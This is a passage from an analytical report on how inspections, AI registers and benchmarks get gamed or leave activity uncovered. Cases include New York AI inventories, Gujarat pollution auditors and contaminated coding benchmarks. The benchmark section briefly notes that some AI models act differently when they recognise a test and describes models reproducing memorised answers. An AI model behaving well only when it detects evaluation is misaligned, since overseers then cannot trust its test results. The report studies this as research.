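The lower figures from Nong's study are close to the 2023 shares for all or most models, so the two analyses may conflict less than they appear to. A hospital that tests only one of its 20 models counts toward the 82%. The more demanding measures improved considerably in a year.

In 2024, another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether they had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did so for bias. That leaves only about 3% and 5%, respectively, that said they had not tested. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, the hospital may have trouble acting on a test result.

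Two thirds of hospitals said a committee or task force dedicated to predictive AI was responsible for evaluating it. Such groups are visible structures of the kind Edelman described, but the survey cannot show how thoroughly they work. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and only 51% of those invited in 2024 responded, although the analysts weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals.

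The University of Minnesota's summary of Nong's study cites money and expertise as reasons for the gaps. Hospitals with more of both were more likely to test their models, while poorer ones often bought models off the shelf. This is a problem of poor coverage, and neither analysis can show that review moved models to places where nobody tests them, because neither followed hospitals as a review requirement took effect.

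### Registers that rely on self-reporting

To list an AI tool in a register, an agency must know that it has the tool, decide that the register's definition covers it, complete the fields and keep them up to date. Failure at any of the first three steps can leave a tool missing or poorly described, and a reader usually cannot tell which step failed. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 entries from national and international lists. They distinguished fields that a register lacks from fields that agencies leave blank. Only the US register had fields on appeals, and only the US and Dutch registers had fields on risks. The US register had the most fields but was the least complete, with an average of 54.9% filled in.

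Registers remain uncommon. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, although 58% have some kind of AI transparency framework.

New York City has required its agencies to report some of their algorithmic tools each year, but it still doesn't know everything they use. The New York State Comptroller first audited the city's management of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. The city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had no complete inventory of AI tools, relied on agencies to report their own and conducted some risk assessments only voluntarily. The city replied that its latest annual report, in March, contained a record number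 of tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

One gap from the 2023 audit shows how a tool can be left off a list without anyone hiding it. The city's Department of Buildings said it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. But it let facade inspectors use AI to find defects and did not require them to report it, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. Asking only about the department's own software would miss these tools.

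In April 2025, the Comptroller also published an audit of AI at the state agencies for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. It found that the four agencies were working with insufficient guidance. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls. The auditors predicted that the state's planned inventory would miss some AI uses.

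The first inventory appeared that December and listed 19 tools from 13 of about 100 agencies. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) compared it with contracts and public statements and found several omissions. The motor vehicles department had listed two tools but not the facial recognition it had used against fraud since 2010. Two agencies used the same threat-monitoring service, Dataminr, but only one had listed it. The state's technology office, which published the list, warned that it had not independently validated the entries.

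The inventory failed to cover the facial recognition system, but it cannot have driven the system out of sight, because the system was in use about 15 years before the inventory existed. The other omissions may also have innocent explanations. Agencies could ask the state to withhold entries for privacy or safety, and the rules cover only tools that "directly impact the public". A police force might decide that software that only alerts its officers does not meet that description. Zou's comparison shows that the public list is incomplete, but not why each tool is missing.

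A register can give companies stronger reasons to report. In China, a company cannot legally offer a public-facing AI service without registering it, and regulators review detailed technical information first. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms by November 2025. But the public sees only basic facts about each, and Pi and colleagues were unsure whether officials have the capacity to verify everything companies submit.

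### Counting AI in the American and British governments

The American federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over the previous year, calculated from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026) reports an increase of nearly 70%, which is consistent with the 2024 total of 2,133 that PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives.

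Neither percentage measures how much AI use grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use had not changed much. It had started to include research uses that it previously left out. Those 407 extra entries account for more than a quarter of the increase from 2,133. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%, and some of that rise may also reflect better reporting. The inventory also includes planned projects and ones that agencies have already retired.

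The inventory undercounts some everyday uses by design. OMB lets agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively, including drafting documents and writing code, unless a use is high-impact. A chatbot that 10,000 employees use for first drafts can therefore appear as one line, while a small research project gets its own entry. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may withhold entries from the public on legal grounds.

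The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had submitted some incomplete or inaccurate information. The rules have become clearer since then, but Brookings still found that some offices were unsure what to report. It also noted that the inventories leave out AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme.

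Britain's central departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. Only seven records had appeared when the government announced this requirement in February 2024, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. The government later promised that departments would publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool covered by the requirement that they had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that they did. Das and Guha collected 133 records in the summer of 2026.

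That achievement depends on how thoroughly the departments searched. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organisation searches for its own tools and decides which are in scope. Nobody independently verifies the records, and Pi and colleagues found no penalty for failing to publish one.

Das and Guha compared the British register, which had 133 records, with a separate European database, which had 135 from the United Kingdom. They could confirm only six matches. They caution that the two lists may use different definitions and cover different organisations, and that their comparison may have missed matches where names or descriptions differed. The small overlap is a good reason not to treat either list as complete, but it doesn't show that the British records are false.

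### What a growing register can mean

A register can grow because agencies use more AI, report more of what they use, or report more of the easy cases. In an invented example, a city has 200 AI tools, of which 160 are routine and 40 are hard to assess. Its register lists half of each kind, or 100 tools. A year later, it lists 150, and any of the three causes could explain the increase.

| Why the register grew | Tools in use | Routine tools listed | Hard tools listed | Hard tools missing |
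|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More use | 300 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Better reporting | 200 | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| More easy cases | 200 | 140 | 10 | 30 |

At the start, 20 hard tools were missing from the register. Better reporting cuts that number to 10, while in the other two cases it rises to 30. An official who boasts of a record number of entries could be describing any of the three cases. Counting routine and hard tools separately would at least distinguish the last case from the others, but that isn't possible if the register doesn't record risk or difficulty.

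The numbers in the last case could result from either displacement or poor coverage. It is displacement if the ten hard tools that disappeared from the list are still in use and their owners removed them to avoid questions. If the owners retired those tools, and other departments started using ten new hard tools without knowing about the register, the problem is poor coverage.

### Uses that lost the high-impact label

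Of these registers, the federal inventory has the closest thing to evidence of displacement. Agencies had until early April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum risk management standards or end them. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around that time. Some added detail, while others removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Once an agency removes the label, it no longer has to meet those standards for that use, even though the use may stay on the public list.

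Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had marked as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 (about 15%) lost it. The 32 included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Eight other uses gained the label.

The definition had changed between the two inventories. The Biden administration's category covered AI that controls or significantly influences an outcome, while the Trump administration's covers AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Agencies cited the narrower wording for more than half of the downgrades. Like New York City's hiring law, this wording lets an organisation avoid a duty by describing a system as one influence among several. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that the phrase could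 confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

If an agency removed a label to avoid the April standards, and would otherwise have met them, it displaced the remaining risk. If it applied the new definition honestly, the use is no longer covered because the government narrowed its own rules. NASA says it first identified three uses as potentially high-impact and decided after a thorough assessment that they did not qualify. Across the government, 110 uses were likewise presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Finding out which of these judgements were sound would require watching how officials use the software's output when they make decisions.

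## Gaming inspections and tests

An inspector who takes measurements is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one who reads a plan. But each measurement covers only one quantity over one period, and somebody has to take it honestly. A company can get a good result through audit gaming: behaving well only during the inspection, influencing the inspector, or improving only what the inspector measures. The best evidence comes from pollution control and insurance, where researchers could compare the official result with a second measure of the same risk.

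### Clean air on monitored days

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls during the test. The same cars emitted far more pollution on the road. The regulators' instruments worked, but they measured the cars' emissions only in a laboratory.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, the economist Eric Zou (2021) looked for behaviour like Volkswagen's across the United States. Federal law limits the fine particles in a county's air. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter permits and it may lose federal highway money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1993 that a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled the air every day and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets many sites sample every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead.

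A satellite passes over these sites every day, whether or not they are sampling. Zou used its readings to estimate particle pollution around 1,193 of them between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so they cannot easily explain the gap. The gap did not appear on the same dates around sites that sampled every day, and it disappeared where a site that sampled every six days closed.

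The gap was much larger than average when it mattered most to counties. It was more than 7% after a month in which a county's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the county's air had recently been clean. If a county had a 7% gap all year and a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre, its monitored days would average about 14.6, and it would meet the limit of 15 that applied at the time. The satellite measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, so its percentages may not apply exactly to ground monitors.

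Zou suspected local governments more than factories, because the governments see recent readings and share the consequences of failing. Many issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimated that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap.

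The pollution on unmonitored days was probably risk that monitoring didn't cover rather than risk it had displaced from monitored days. When a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have sampled and barely changed on the rest. If factories had been postponing their dirtiest work until unmonitored days, those days should have become cleaner after the closure. But the readings made the air look cleaner than it was, and a county that met the limit because of them could avoid rules that might have cleaned its air every day.

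More frequent sampling made this harder. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at the ones far from any daily monitor.

A local government that runs its own air monitors may also switch them off to avoid recording bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of such shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. These shutdowns make average air quality look better because they leave out readings from dirty days.

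### Auditors chosen by the polluter

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants that were likely to pollute heavily to commission an environmental audit every year. For most of these plants, a private firm visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

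*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. An auditor who took them all would have charged more than a rival and reported worse results.

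The researchers and the regulator tried a different system at 233 plants in 2009 and 2010, and left 240 similar plants under the old one. They chose between the two groups at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
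- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. The ordinary auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The false reports clustered just under the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good.

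| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, though some misreporting continued, as the table shows. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

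The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

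The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over it.

Honest audits also give a dirty plant a reason to avoid being audited, and the route-choice model predicts that some plants will do so. The new system had no visible effect on avoidance. In the second year, 70% of plants under the new system filed an audit, compared with 64% under the old one, a difference that could be due to chance. A factory is hard to hide, and a plant that failed to file risked closure. Duflo and colleagues did find signs that some of the dirtiest plants under the old system were not filing. They attributed this to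 the regulator's penalties, which gave the plants furthest above the limit the most reason not to file.

The old audits hid pollution, though nothing in the experiment suggests that they moved it from one place to another. Hiding it still did harm, since emissions fell once the regulator could expect honest reports. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

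The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The results cover only two years. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might find a way to influence the colleges.

Evidence from China suggests that inspectors may not stay independent even when the inspected party doesn't choose them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies cities that signed contracts with the firms assigned to run their air pollution monitors. Recorded pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. The timing suggests that a city can buy influence over a firm it did not choose by giving it other work. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because the air may really have become cleaner. In Gujarat,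 the colleges' repeat readings offered some protection against such side payments.

### Riskier bonds with the same rating

An insurer can satisfy an honest inspector and still take more risk if the inspector's measure is coarse. American insurers keep most of their investments in bonds, and regulators require them to hold capital in case borrowers default. In *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, Becker and Ivashina (2015) studied how insurers chose bonds under rules that sorted the bonds into six categories by credit rating.

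An insurer needed $0.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated from AAA down to A, $0.96 for BBB bonds, and $16.96 for CCC bonds, which are far more likely to default. But two bonds in the same category required the same capital even if investors thought one was much riskier and demanded a higher yield to hold it. By choosing the riskier bond, an insurer could earn more without changing the figure its regulator checked.

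Becker and Ivashina compared insurers with mutual funds and pension funds, which these capital rules do not cover. Insurers preferred the safer rating categories, as the regulators intended, but within a category they preferred the riskier bonds. In their summary of the research, insurers held 72% of the lowest-yielding quarter of newly issued bonds rated A or better, and 88% of the highest-yielding quarter. These figures cover 2004 to mid-2007 and count only bonds held by the three kinds of investor. An earlier draft (Becker and Ivashina 2012) reported a wider difference, 63% against 86%, but included BBB bonds, which required insurers to hold more capital.

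The extra yield compensated investors for real risk. Within the top category, the quarter of bonds that investors considered riskiest had a 6% chance of falling to a lower category in the next three months, compared with 1% for the safest quarter. The insurers that most favoured high yields also lost the most stock market value in the financial crisis, according to CFA Institute's *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market (Digest Summary)* (2016).

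This is better evidence of displacement than the pollution studies provide, because insurers bought different bonds instead of merely looking safer. Insurers with little capital to spare did this most, which suggests that the rule was part of the reason. It was not the whole reason, because the practice disappeared in late 2007 and returned in late 2009 while the capital charges stayed the same. There was also no comparison group of similar insurers not subject to the rule, so we can't tell what insurers would have bought without it.

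It is harder to say whether total risk rose. If an insurer had not bought a risky bond, a pension fund might have, so some of the risk only changed hands. But riskier companies issued more bonds when insurers were most eager for yield, and some of that borrowing might not have happened otherwise. The rule also reduced insurers' risk by keeping them away from the lowest ratings. In 2021, American regulators introduced a finer scale for life insurers' bonds, which leaves insurers less room to pick riskier bonds within each category.

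### Benchmarks that models have already seen

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method for scoring the answers. Developers and buyers use an AI model's score to predict how well it will handle other problems of the same kind. The prediction is unreliable if the model's training data included the problems, just as an exam is a poor measure of what students know if they have already read the answers.

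SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard programming benchmark. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to change the code to fix it. Automated tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works. Because the projects are public, their code, including the fixes that human programmers wrote, can easily end up in a model's training data.

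Suppose one model can solve 60% of such problems by its own ability, but also remembers the fixes for 100 of the 500. It solves those 100 and 60% of the other 400, and scores 68%. A second model that is better at programming but remembers no fixes scores 65%, so a buyer who trusts the scores will choose the worse model.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

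OpenAI also found that many of the tests were faulty. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had not reliably solved, and judged 59.4% of them so flawed that even a very capable programmer would find them extremely hard or impossible to solve. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't ask for.

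The two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the fix can pass a test that demands a name the problem doesn't mention, but one that has never seen the fix will probably fail. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them without prior knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have depended on memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which is worth about six percentage points.

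In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many AI benchmarks, labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems contained errors. Epoch cuts off the model's internet access and deletes the later history of each project so that the model can't look up the human fix. This prevents cheating during the test but can't remove what the model learned in training.

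Test scores can be inflated without anyone intending it. A developer that trains a model on public code may unknowingly include the test's answers, and the company then has no reason to question the high score.

A model can also pass the tests without cheating and still write poor code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The sample covers only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and maintainers may reject code for its style as well as for its faults. Even so, working programmers care about qualities that the tests don't measure.

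A benchmark that no longer measures ability well increases risk only if someone relies on its score, for example by letting a model change important software without supervision. Neither OpenAI nor METR measured how often that happens. When a company is checking whether a model has become dangerously capable, faulty tests that reject correct answers are a more dangerous problem than memorised answers, because they make the model look less capable than it is. Memorised answers make it look more capable, which may cause a false alarm.

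Safety tests can be too narrow in the same way. Suppose testers check in English whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and the developer improves its refusals only in English. The model is no worse in Hindi than before, so the risk there is uncovered. If the developer moved staff from Hindi to English to raise the score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of checked and unchecked work would predict, some of the risk in Hindi would be displaced. The English score would be the same in both cases. Some models also act differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use even in English.

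### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also improve a published score by choosing among their results. Leaderboards, which rank models by score, allow this if a developer can test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten scores will be about three points too high on average. A rival that tests one equally good model will seem about three points worse, although neither company has falsified anything.

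Some of the advantage is real if the versions differ in quality and the developer releases the one that scored best. A reader can't tell how much is luck without knowing how many versions the developer tried. The published score is easier to interpret if the leaderboard also shows the number of attempts, or if the developer has to retest the chosen version on new problems.

The New York City employers who paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then didn't publish them made a similar choice. An auditor whom the employer chose and paid also has much the same reason to be lenient as auditors had under Gujarat's old system, since a strict one may lose the next contract. The money a good reputation brings may keep some auditors from being lenient, though. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, so the arrangement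 between AI companies and their auditors is a common one.

Regulators could copy much of the Gujarat system by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and having someone else repeat part of their work. But repeating an AI audit is harder than repeating a pollution reading. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, while two AI auditors may honestly reach different conclusions because they chose different data and tests. A disagreement between them is therefore weaker evidence that one deliberately skewed the result. The auditors would need to agree on at least some of the tests beforehand and keep those tests secret from the developer.

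An AI auditor may also need months to understand a complicated system, and a regulator that assigned a new auditor every year would lose the benefit of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial auditing, where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and suggested longer assignments. Longer assignments would help an AI auditor know the system better but also give the auditor more time to grow close to the company.

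## How much activity moves when only part of a field is watched

When a rule covers only part of a field, people can move their activity to the part it doesn't cover. Economists have estimated how much activity moved in mortgage lending and industrial pollution, and criminologists have tested hundreds of times whether crime moves when the police concentrate on one place. Their results range from no movement to enough movement to cancel everything the rule achieved. The percentages are hard to compare because each is a share of a different quantity.

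### Mortgages from shadow banks

Shadow banks' share of new American mortgages rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) asked how much of that growth came from stricter treatment of banks and how much from better technology, since some shadow banks let people apply almost entirely online.

The researchers studied four changes that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had to build up more capital. New rules made it more expensive for them to own servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments. Banks paid large settlements in mortgage lawsuits. Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient regulator, and put the lenders it had supervised under other agencies. Banks in some counties were more exposed to these changes than banks in others, so the researchers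 could compare counties.

Shadow banks gained more market share in counties where banks were more exposed to the changes. Where banks had to raise unusually large amounts of capital (one standard deviation above the average), shadow banks gained an extra 3.4 percentage points of the market. The equivalent figures for the other changes were 1.2 to 2.0 points, and the average gain across counties was about 20 points. The timing also fits, since shadow banks' share jumped in 2011 in the counties where the lenient regulator had overseen the most lending, and in 2013, when the servicing rule became final, in the counties whose banks relied most on servicing rights.

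To estimate the total effect, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which borrowers choose a lender by interest rate and convenience. In the model, shadow banks would hardly have grown if regulation and technology had stayed as they were in 2008. Stricter regulation alone adds about 12 percentage points to their market share and better technology alone adds about 6, which leaves 2 points of the growth unexplained. Regulation therefore accounts for about 60% of the growth. In an earlier draft, Buchak and colleagues attributed 55% to regulation and 35% to technology.

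The model estimates the regulatory burden from the business that banks lost for reasons other than price and convenience, so that estimate would also include the effect of anything else that made banks reluctant to lend.

The 60% is also a share of shadow banks' growth, not of banks' original lending. If banks made about 70 of every 100 mortgages at the start and regulation moved 12 of those 70 to shadow banks, it displaced about 17% of banks' lending.

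The loans that moved were only slightly riskier. Among mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, bought from lenders, shadow banks' customers defaulted more often than banks' customers by about as much as one would expect if their credit scores were three points lower. Buchak and colleagues warn against assuming that the shift was harmful. Shadow banks do not fund themselves with insured deposits, which may make the banking system more stable, but they rely heavily on government guarantees.

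### Pollution that moved to rivers and sister plants

American limits on airborne particles led some counties to look cleaner on monitored days, and they also changed what factories did with their waste. When a county exceeds a limit, permits there become stricter, mainly affecting factories within about a kilometre of the monitor that recorded the bad air. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) compared these factories with others that faced no such rules and found that the regulated factories released 105% more pollution into water.

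Some equipment that cleans the air produces dirty water. A scrubber, for example, sprays water and chemicals into exhaust gas to capture pollutants, and the plant then has to dispose of the liquid. The 2016 draft of the paper mentions a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the waste into the Allegheny River.

Water pollution can double without cancelling the improvement in the air. In the draft, Gibson estimated that regulated plants cut their particle emissions by 38%, and plants generally released about six times as much into the air as into water. On those figures, a plant that started with 600 pounds in the air and 100 in the water would remove 228 pounds from the air and add 105 to the water. But weight is a poor guide to harm, because a pound of one chemical in a river may do more damage than a pound of another in the air. Three earlier studies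 found no sign that air rules pushed pollution into other channels. Gibson argues that analyses of whole counties mix regulated plants with unregulated ones.

Companies also moved air pollution between their own plants. When the rules tightened for one plant, air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants rose by 11%, according to the published paper. The draft put the rise at 13%. By its calculation, an average company with a regulated plant cut 4,772 pounds at its regulated plants and added 2,740 pounds at about 21 others, which offset 57% of the cut. The same calculation with the published 11% gives an offset of about 49%. The pollution that moved was between 18% and 22% of everything the regulated plants had emitted before the rules.

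Gibson found no sign that pollution also moved to plants with other owners. A company can shift production between its own sites more easily than a rival can take over its customers. The harm may also have fallen by more than the weight of pollution did, because the pollution moved to counties with cleaner air and about a third as many people.

Two related studies suggest that more activity can move. In one of them, *Intrafirm Leakage*, Soliman examined ozone rules under the same law and found that companies with both regulated and unregulated plants completely offset their cuts, partly by moving plants out of regulated areas.

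The other study concerns a rule that requires power plants above a certain size to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, which makes it the closest of these cases to an AI register. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) reports that companies lowered emission rates at the plants subject to the rule. But where those companies also owned plants too small to report, emission rates at the small plants rose by 25% to 60%. Those percentages cover only the small plants, so they don't show how much of the improvement at the large plants was offset.

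### Clothing orders sent to unapproved factories

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were in production there said they had not placed orders with any of its factories. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021) studied how orders end up in places like this, using records from a company that places orders with factories on behalf of clothing brands.

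The company kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. A factory on the list could pass an order to another factory, but it was supposed to tell the buyer. In practice, factories told the buyer only when the other factory was also on the list. Of 32,477 orders delivered between October 2013 and May 2014, 36.4% went to an unlisted factory without the buyer's permission.

Factories and countries varied widely around that average. Of the 226 factories, 128 never passed on an order in this way, 26 always did, and the other 72 passed on about half of their orders. The rate was 54.5% in Vietnam and 48% in China, but only 0.15% in Bangladesh, where the collapse had drawn the world's attention.

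The factories did little to hide their subcontracting. The company's own staff checked the quality of every order during production, and a factory that had subcontracted an order would tell them where it was being made. The company didn't record these locations until the Rana Plaza collapse.

Caro and colleagues then looked at which orders went to unlisted factories. If a factory had sent its previous order to an unlisted factory, it was 31 percentage points more likely to do the same with the next, perhaps because busy factories use others for their overflow. A price 25% below the factory's usual one raised the chance by about 3 points, and a well-known brand lowered it by about 8. Contrary to expectation, orders with more time were more likely to go to unlisted factories, possibly because they were for simple clothes that a small workshop can make.

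The 36.4% doesn't measure how much work the list displaced. Subcontracting had always existed, according to an article about the research in IESE Insight, a business school publication. An overloaded factory would send work elsewhere with or without a list, and the study has no comparison with a period or a company that lacked one. The list may have displaced many of these orders or none. An unlisted factory may also be safe, although the buyer has no way to know.

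### Crime that mostly stayed put

Research on crime is the best evidence against assuming that activity generally moves elsewhere when only part of a field is watched. People often object to local crime prevention for this reason, saying criminals will just move nearby. If that were generally true, a rule that covered only some AI deployments would be unlikely to work.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down their results by how crime might have moved. A spillover benefit means crime also fell somewhere the project did not cover.

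| How crime might move | Tests | Found displacement | Found a spillover benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To other methods | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All tests | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore the exception, and benefits spread about as often. The percentages are shares of tests, not of crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the reviewers recorded displacement whenever the evidence was "consistent with" it, so a small shift counts as much as a large one. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the amounts, and in those, when crime moved to another place, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

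Later reviews support this. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, collected 78 tests of policing concentrated on small, high-crime areas, and 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Crime in the surrounding streets was more likely to fall than to rise. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* reviewed 43 studies of projects that covered larger areas and concluded that displacement was uncommon there too, which is some evidence against the possibility that offenders had moved further away than researchers looked.

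Braga and colleagues, however, mention a recent study that found modest displacement. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues report in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* that the first evaluation of foot patrols in violent parts of Philadelphia found some as well. Other displacement may go unmeasured, because an offender who switches from burglary to internet fraud, or moves to a city that shares no data, will not appear in the figures.

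The encouraging results also come mainly from tests of geographic movement. In the 300 tests of other kinds of movement, most showed no displacement, but it appeared in 28%, and spillover benefits appeared in 17%. These tests are the better comparison for AI because someone who swaps an approved AI tool for a personal account changes the method without changing location.

Crime often doesn't move elsewhere because offenders need another opportunity that is nearby, familiar and worth the effort, and the alternatives are worse. After police closed streets and stepped up patrols around a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade because it was no longer an easy way to make money. The benefits of a crime prevention project can also spread beyond its area, because offenders don't know exactly where it ends and overestimate its reach. Employees who know their employer monitors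 some AI tools might similarly become more careful with all of them.

### What makes displacement large

In the two cases where the amounts allow a rough estimate, about a fifth of the regulated activity moved. Two cases are too few to show what is typical, and both estimates depend on several assumptions. But a rule that displaced that much activity would usually still be worth having. In the earlier example with a break-even share of 50%, displacing 20% of uses would increase total harm only if those uses became more than three times as harmful as they were before review.

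Displacement seems larger when people have a close substitute for the activity a rule covers. Shadow banks' mortgages were a close substitute for banks' mortgages because the interest rates were almost the same and a borrower needs only one mortgage. But Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that shadow banks replaced banks only for loans that were easy to sell, not for loans a lender has to keep and fund itself.

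A chatbot on a personal account is a very close substitute for one that an employer supplies, since it may run on the same model and costs little or nothing. It is a much poorer substitute when the work depends on the employer's own data and systems. A recruiter can paste one CV into a chatbot on a phone, but can't use it to rank 100,000 applicants from the company's database.

Detection also matters, although the clothing factories show that people need not hide if nobody writes down what they say. Using a chatbot on a phone leaves the employer with no record. A high-volume hiring or lending system is harder to hide because it involves a supplier, invoices, connections to other software and thousands of people who receive a decision. Secret use is therefore unlikely, but the system can still escape review. New York employers could openly avoid the hiring law by giving a tool's score less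 weight, and better detection would not have stopped them.

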